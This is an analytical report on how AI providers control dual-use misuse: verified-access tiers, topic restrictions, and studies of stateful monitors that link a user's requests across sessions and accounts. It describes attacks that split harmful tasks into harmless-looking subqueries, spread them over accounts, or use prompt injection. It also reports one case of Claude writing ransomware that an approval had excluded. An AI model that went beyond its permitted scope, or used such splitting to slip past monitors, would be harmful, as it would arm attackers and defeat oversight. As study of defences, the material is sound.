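Approved users still face restrictions. Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data in every tier, and it warns approved users that its classifiers may block permitted work. It aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse.

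Both companies also run programmes for biology. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. OpenAI reserves GPT-Rosalind, a model built for life sciences research, for approved customers. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) names Amgen, Moderna, Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute among GPT-Rosalind's first users.

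Verified access works best when it relies on evidence independent of the user's questions. For example, a company register or an accreditation body can confirm that a testing firm exists. The firm can then ask about weaknesses without justifying each question, and the provider can be stricter with unverified users.

The obvious risk is that applicants use false credentials. The operator who built spying tools aimed at people in Iran used accounts in 16 one-person organisations. Anthropic's rules would make it harder to get Red Team Access this way. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, and it must name at least two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work. A government that wanted access could probably still create a firm that met these conditions, or pressure a genuine one.

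The terms of OpenAI's security programme treat false information in an application as a serious breach of contract and forbid members to share their credentials. These terms should deter a company with a reputation to lose, but they are less of a threat to someone using a stolen identity. OpenAI says it doesn't expect its measures to prevent all misuse.

Verification also establishes who a user is more reliably than what they are doing. An approved employee can misuse their access, or a thief can take over the account. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* reports that Claude wrote ransomware after Anthropic had approved the account, although the approval email had excluded ransomware. This is one person's test, but it suggests that rules for approved users also need enforcement.

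Access is unequal even when every check works. Independent researchers can't apply for the higher security tiers. The academic plan in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* covers only labs at US universities. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, from October 2026, says the company considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, but they can exclude researchers for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

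AppSec Santa suggests that the early approvals favoured people with a public record, such as published findings or conference talks. Such a record is useful evidence because it is hard to fake, but newcomers don't have one and may need access to the model to build one.

Identity checks also reduce users' privacy. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* notes that Anthropic might store a copy of a user's identity document, a photo or video, and measurements of the face. But the lack of such checks can hurt users more. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign users from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not immediately tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

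### Restricting only a few topics

A provider could instead answer most dual-use questions and restrict a short list of the most dangerous topics. Ordinary users would seldom notice, and flags would be correct more often because malicious users would presumably make up a larger share of the people asking about those topics. If one in 1,000 of those people were malicious, about 8% of the people flagged by the detector from the earlier example would be malicious, instead of 0.09%.

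This approach works unless the attacker can split the task into questions that all fall outside the list. The biology results suggest such a list would stop questions whose purpose is already obvious, but would miss much of the laboratory help.

A provider can widen the list to include closely related questions. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and acknowledges that it blocks content that is very likely harmless. As the margin widens, the narrow restriction becomes more like a broad one.

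Axios reports that more than 100 scientists have called instead for tighter controls on sensitive biological data used to train AI systems. A model not trained on such data could answer ordinary questions more freely, since it would have fewer dangerous facts to reveal. But its answers might be less useful to researchers who study those dangers, and the controls wouldn't stop a model from inferring hazards from ordinary biology.

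### Where to draw the line

Suppose a provider has to decide whether to refuse everyone its detector flags. If p is the share of flagged users who are malicious, refusing is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × c,

where H is the average harm that refusing a malicious user prevents and c is the average cost of refusing an innocent one. With one check, p is 0.09%, so H has to be about 1,100 times c. With two independent checks, about 12 times is enough. People who disagree about dual-use answers mostly disagree about H and c.

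Supporters of broad restrictions in the gravest areas argue that H is enormous there. If only a few people have the skills to build a biological weapon, a model that supplies those skills removes one of the main obstacles. Anthropic says its assessments show that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities available nowhere else. It also cites the 2026 threat assessment in which US intelligence agencies said that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

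Anthropic also argues that with a broad block on biology, it could release Fable 5 to everyone else without waiting weeks or months for a more precise classifier. Biologists could still use Opus 5 in the meantime, so they lost very little compared with a delayed release. This is a good argument for a temporary block, but it gets weaker the longer the block lasts.

Opponents of broad restrictions reply that H is often small because the knowledge is already public. If a textbook or an unrestricted model would give the same answer, refusing prevents no harm. Tests by Brown and colleagues give mixed support for this, since an attacker with a strong open-weight model gained nothing from GPT-5 but did gain from Gemini 2.5. Even when each fact is public, the facts can be hard to find, check and combine. The gain in practical laboratory knowledge in experiments by Russinovich and colleagues is some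 evidence that frontier models can help with these tasks, at least on paper.

The other objection is that c is larger than it looks, because refusing a defender can also cause harm. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber helped it find more than 400 kernel flaws that could give an attacker greater control of one widely used operating system. If safeguards had blocked that work, attackers might have found some of the flaws first. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* similarly argues that people who prepare for epidemics need frontier models.

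Security companies add that criminals don't face the same restrictions. An executive at the security firm ArmorCode told SecurityBrief that attackers "have never waited for permission to use powerful AI". ArmorCode has verified access to Claude and a product to sell, so it isn't neutral. The claim is only partly true, because frontier models refuse criminals too. One attacker in the Talos logs had to switch to a model without safeguards. Still, criminals can lie or use stolen accounts, while honest testers have to wait for approval.

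The case for broad restriction is stronger in biology than in security. A developer can often fix a software flaw soon after a tester finds it, so answering the tester's question reduces the danger. A vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute, and an epidemic can't be reversed. But the biology results mean that a restriction broad enough to work would also apply to vaccine developers, so a reliable way to verify them is more important.

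OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) takes a middle position on security, arguing that powerful tools should reach defenders broadly but that access should grow with trust. The company is more restrictive in biology. Independent security researchers can apply for Daybreak Blue, but biologists need an organisation to apply for the biology programme. OpenAI also limits its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to institutions, and concedes there that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers".

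## Monitoring accounts instead of single prompts

If one question doesn't show whether a user is a vaccine researcher or an attacker, the user's other questions may help the provider tell. A *stateful monitor* records a user's requests and evaluates them together, much as a database auditor checks a new query against earlier ones. Unlike the auditor, the monitor has to guess what the user intends to do with the answers, and a user can lose their account instead of a single answer if the guess is wrong.

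### What a monitor stores and what it can do

The firm in the office example could record which cities each employee has not yet ruled out. The replies about leases and permits leave only Cork and Dresden. The list of job advertisements would rule out Dresden, so the monitor could withhold it. A chatbot provider has no such list of possible answers, so it must store something more general, such as recent requests, the most suspicious requests, a list of what the user has obtained, or groups of similar requests from many accounts.

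The simplest record is a window of recent requests. The model that reads it can process only a limited amount of text, and Brown and colleagues assume room for 30 prompts. If an employee asks about leases in January and job advertisements in March, the lease question will probably have dropped out of the window by then. Brown and colleagues therefore use a classifier to score each prompt when it arrives, and keep the 30 most suspicious, however old they are. The lease question then stays until 30 others score higher. This helps only if the classifier scores it at least slightly higher than ordinary questions.

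A small store also costs less than rereading everything. If a monitor rereads the whole history at each of N requests, and each request is ℓ tokens long, it reads a total of

ℓ × N(N + 1) / 2

tokens. For 400 requests of 1,000 tokens each, that is about 80 million tokens, compared with at most 12 million for a store of 30 prompts.

The monitor can run before the model's reply goes out or afterwards. Only a check before the reply can withhold the last piece an attacker needs, but it makes the user wait. A later check can use a slower model or a human reviewer, and it can still stop the user's next attempt.

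When the monitor flags a user, the provider can refuse the request, answer in less detail, send the record to a reviewer or close the account. Closing an innocent user's account does more harm than refusing one request, because the user loses everything they use the account for. None of these responses can take back the answers an attacker has already received.

### How well a monitor can rank subqueries and users

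Brown and colleagues measured detection by *AUC*, short for "area under the curve". If a monitor gives every prompt a suspicion score, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The harmful subqueries came from BSD, the researchers' set of questions that frontier models refuse, and the harmless ones came from WMDP questions, which the same models answer. The researchers first tested Llama Guard 3, a standard guard model, and then trained it on a fifth of the prompts. They then gave two models the store of each user's most suspicious prompts.

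| Monitor | Jailbreaks | Subqueries, no history | With the user's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.71 | 0.60 | not reported |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B), trained | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | not reported | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Subqueries were harder to detect than jailbreaks, even after training. The store helped the larger model much more than the trained guard model. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's better use of the material in its prompt.

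The test was hard in that both kinds of subquery concerned hazardous science, so the monitor could not tell them apart by topic. But the same small Qwen model wrote all the subqueries. This made the test easy for the trained guard model in one respect, since it was tested on the same style of attack it was trained on.

Knowing how many flagged users are innocent requires the monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, which can't be derived from an AUC of 0.86 alone. Brown and colleagues set each monitor to catch 90% of the harmful cases and varied how many of a malicious user's prompts were harmful. When one in 100 was harmful, precision was 1.5% for a classifier that judged prompts separately and 13.0% for the store. When one in 4,000 was harmful, precision was practically zero for the classifier and 17.4% for the store.

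The store therefore handled harmless traffic much better, but more than 80% of its flags were wrong in every version of the test. (The paper calls this percentage the false-positive rate, which normally means the share of innocent users who get flagged.) The proposed policy blocks all further requests from a flagged user, so the provider would lock out four to seven innocent users for each malicious one. The ratio would be worse for a service with a smaller share of malicious users than the simulation had.

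### Judging a conversation as it grows

A simpler kind of monitor follows one conversation. In 2025, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed a *sequential monitor*, a language model that rereads the user's requests each time a new one arrives and estimates the probability that, taken together, they are malicious. The model needs only a written instruction. The researchers tried several instructions, including a plain one, one with a list of harms, and one that asked the monitor to suggest up to five possible goals and rate each.

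The DecomposedHarm data set includes harmful agent tasks split into requests that look harmless, and people checked the splits. It also marks the request at which the harm becomes achievable. The monitor got credit for any flag up to that point, so a monitor that flagged every conversation at the first message would have been credited with catching every attack.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) retested these monitors with stricter timing rules in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They took 582 harmful and 583 harmless task lists from DecomposedHarm and had a Gemma model play the agent and simulate its tools. Nearly half of the full benchmark's roughly 6,200 transcripts concern *prompt injection*, in which an instruction hidden in something the agent reads, such as an email, makes it do a different task.

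They defined a *harm window* W that opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it carries out the overall goal. Suppose an agent looks up leases for the employee, starts eliminating cities, and finally emails the name "Cork" to a newspaper. The window would open at the elimination and close at the email. If t* is the monitor's first flag, the aim is to maximise

Pr[t* is in W | harmful conversation]

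while flagging at most 10% of harmless conversations. The table gives results for the split tasks, with Gemma also acting as the monitor.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| All requests and tool results (Yueh-Han's plain instruction) | 0.945 | 94.4% | 13.6% |
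| The whole conversation, judging the tasks | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotes picked out of the conversation | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Reading the history raised the share of harmful conversations flagged from 78% to about 95%. The figures for the window are somewhat too high because Pramod and colleagues chose the best threshold after seeing the results. With thresholds fixed in advance, these figures fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

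Nearly all the flags outside the window were early, so the monitors usually acted before the task was complete. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found that 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message. For two others, the window was probably labeled a few steps late, and only one had no good reason. A warning during preparation may help a provider stop an attack, but it is weaker grounds for closing an account, because the user may have had another purpose or might not have continued.

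With two of Yueh-Han's instructions, which included worked examples, the monitor gave the highest possible score to between 10% and 31% of harmless conversations, so no threshold could keep false alarms within the 10% limit. Even 10% would be far too many for a large service. With Gemma, five of the six combinations of main monitor and attack type had no usable threshold at a 2% limit.

Pramod and colleagues also rewrote harmful conversations so that the agent refused before it did anything harmful. For most models, the monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the rewritten conversations. The monitor that judged the tasks often treated the refusal as evidence of malice. A provider using this monitor might penalise an honest user for a request that a cautious model had declined.

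A monitor built for split tasks may also be useless against other attacks. The monitor that judged the tasks had an AUC of 0.521 on prompt injection, barely better than chance, while the one that judged the agent's actions had an AUC of 0.985.

Every conversation in the benchmark is synthetic, and language models also labelled the message where each window opened. When two models labelled the same 40 conversations, they chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of cases. The exact timing figures depend on these labels, but the large differences between monitors probably don't.

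### Recording what the user has obtained

A conversation monitor starts over when the user opens a new session. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) first measured how splitting a harmful project affects its success rate. They gave nine models two harmful projects, each in three forms, and counted an attempt as successful if it produced at least half of the items on a checklist. On average, 18.7% of attempts succeeded when the whole project was in one prompt, 26% when it was spread over one conversation, and 37.4% when each part had its own session. Splitting did not raise the success rate for every model.

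Their monitor, Magnet, records what the user has received instead of what they asked for, since users can lie about their purpose. Experts first list the capabilities that each kind of attack requires. After each session, a language model reads only the assistant's outputs and marks each capability 1 if the session supplied it and 0 if it didn't. If vⱼ is the set of marks for session j, the user's record after n sessions is

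V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ.

A capability therefore stays marked once any session has supplied it. Magnet flags the user when V contains a chosen share of the capabilities for any one attack. In the office example, the three lists would be the capabilities. A threshold of two out of three would flag the employee before the last list, but it would also flag a manager who needed leases and permits for ordinary work.

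Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. *F1* combines precision and recall (the share of attacks caught) into one number. Magnet's precision is calculated here from its F1 and recall.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Judges the 20 most suspicious messages together | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
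| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

This is good evidence for keeping a history, but weak evidence that Magnet's kind of record is better than a store of suspicious messages. The difference in recall is three points, or about five attacks if half the scenarios were attacks.

Some of the harmless scenarios came from real ChatGPT conversations, which makes them more realistic than simulated ones. But the high precision depends on how common attacks were in the test. Half the scenarios were attacks, and Magnet's scores imply that it flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if one user in 100,000 were malicious, as in the earlier example, only about 0.02% of the users it flagged would be malicious.

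Because marks never disappear, the risk of a false accusation grows with use. Suppose each harmless session has a 0.5% chance of earning a particular mark by accident or through ordinary work. After 500 sessions, the user has a 92% chance of having that mark. If an attack requires three such marks and they are independent, the user has a 77% chance of having all three. A provider could reduce this risk by letting marks expire, but it would miss attackers who work slowly.

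Magnet also detects only attacks that experts have already broken down into steps, which makes it better suited to well-understood crimes than to new ones. Isak and Dressman tested two kinds of harm, so it is not yet known how well the method works across a full list of harms.

### Grouping similar requests from different accounts

A store for each user works only if the provider knows which requests come from the same person. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) looked for related requests from any account instead. Davis Brown led both this study and the one that introduced BSD.

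Their monitor gives each request a suspicion score and turns it into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The monitor then adds the request to the nearest group of earlier requests, or starts a new group if none is close enough. It keeps the most suspicious requests in each group. A language model reads these together only if the new request looks fairly suspicious by itself or if the group's highest scores add up to a large enough total. The model then allows or refuses the new request. The monitor added negligible delay to about 99% of traffic.

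For the test, an AI attacker spread security exercises over several accounts. The researchers mixed these conversations with 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones, taken from recordings of coding agents and web chats.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
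| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues report that the advantage of looking across accounts narrows as harmless traffic becomes very large. The narrowing isn't clear in these figures, but both monitors do catch fewer attacks. A refusal rate of 1.47% would also be hard to accept in practice, because a service with a million harmless conversations a day would interrupt 14,700 of them.

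An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one harmful request. The attacker may still have gotten useful answers to the other requests, so the table doesn't show what share of attacks failed. Timing is more informative. The monitor caught attacks about 30% earlier than the standard monitor, measured in attacker turns, and often before the most harmful stages.

Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor, and the researchers improved it in response. The researchers found that it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reused similar attempts in different sessions. They conclude that the monitor helps but does not solve the problem.

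Grouping by content can also put innocent users together. If 200 students on a security course ask about the same exercise, their questions may form a group that looks like a coordinated attack. The language model that reads the group then has to use the wording alone to identify the questions as coursework.

### How close the tests come to real use

None of the monitors described here was tested on a live service. The harmless examples in each test matter most, because they determine how often the monitor appears to flag innocent users.

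| Monitor | Harmless side of the test | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Store for each user (Brown and colleagues) | Simulated users | After any query; timing not measured |
| Sequential monitor (Yueh-Han, tested again by Pramod and colleagues) | Synthetic conversations | After each request, usually before the first harmful action |
| Capability record (Isak and Dressman) | Real ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks | Once the user has enough components; timing not measured |
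| Groups across accounts (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues) | Recorded agent runs and web chats | On each request, while the attack is under way |

The main laboratories investigate accounts as well as prompts, but they publish less about how well this works. Anthropic reconstructed the 2025 espionage campaign from separate sessions and banned the accounts. Its Clio system groups similar conversations to find coordinated abuse, although Brown and colleagues note that it came with no quantitative evaluation. Anthropic's newer classifiers make immediate decisions by checking each message in the context of the conversation so far and passing some to a larger classifier. They don't check the user's other sessions.

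OpenAI has also traced several accounts to one operator. Reports about accounts that the companies caught can't show how many innocent users they flagged.

### Identity checks

A record for each account is less useful when accounts can't be reliably linked to people. Brown and colleagues suggest making disposable accounts harder to open, such as by checking payment details or adopting the rules banks use to identify customers. They point out that opening many accounts already takes an attacker some effort and may itself look unusual.

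These checks would also affect people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as someone asking about an abusive partner or a source preparing to report an employer. Others have no suitable document or bank card. A provider could affect fewer people by asking for identification only when someone wants help with a high-risk subject. Other users could then stay anonymous, but the provider would have less evidence for linking harmless-looking requests.

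Isak and Dressman mention weaker links between accounts, including shared devices, payment methods and internet addresses. A whole office can share one internet address. If a facilities manager there asks about leases, a builder about permits and a recruiter about jobs, the record for that address would contain all three questions that reveal Cork. The monitor would then flag three people for an attack that none of them attempted. Sun and colleagues conclude that stronger identity checks can help match accounts to people, but at the expense of access and privacy.

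### Keeping records for longer

If a provider deletes its records after 30 days, the monitor can't connect the January question about leases with the March question about jobs. Keeping the records for a year would help, but thieves, courts and curious employees could then see a year of users' questions about their health, work and legal troubles.

Of the three kinds of record, a complete history exposes the most about a user. A store of 30 suspicious prompts is much smaller, but it holds the ones most likely to embarrass the user or mislead someone who reads them without the rest of the history. Magnet's marks contain no text, so they are the safest to keep for a long time.

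However, marks alone are poor evidence against a user. Without the output that led to a mark, a reviewer can't check whether it was correct, and the user can't explain it. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the marks with the few outputs that led to them, and delete both after a fixed time.

### Sharing information between providers

A provider can't monitor what an attacker does with another company's model or on their own computer. Isak and Dressman argue for monitoring that doesn't depend on which company's model a person uses, which would require companies to exchange information.

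If companies shared whole conversations, each would hold private material from people who had never agreed to use its service. Sharing only the identifiers of banned accounts, with a short reason for each ban, would expose much less. This would help against someone whom one company had already caught, but not against someone whose requests looked harmless to each company.

Sharing bans also makes mistakes more serious. If five companies act on one mistaken ban, an innocent researcher loses access to all their models. It is worse if each company treats the others' bans as new evidence, because one error then looks like five independent findings. Companies should therefore have a person review each ban before sharing it, describe the evidence, and withdraw the ban everywhere if an appeal succeeds.
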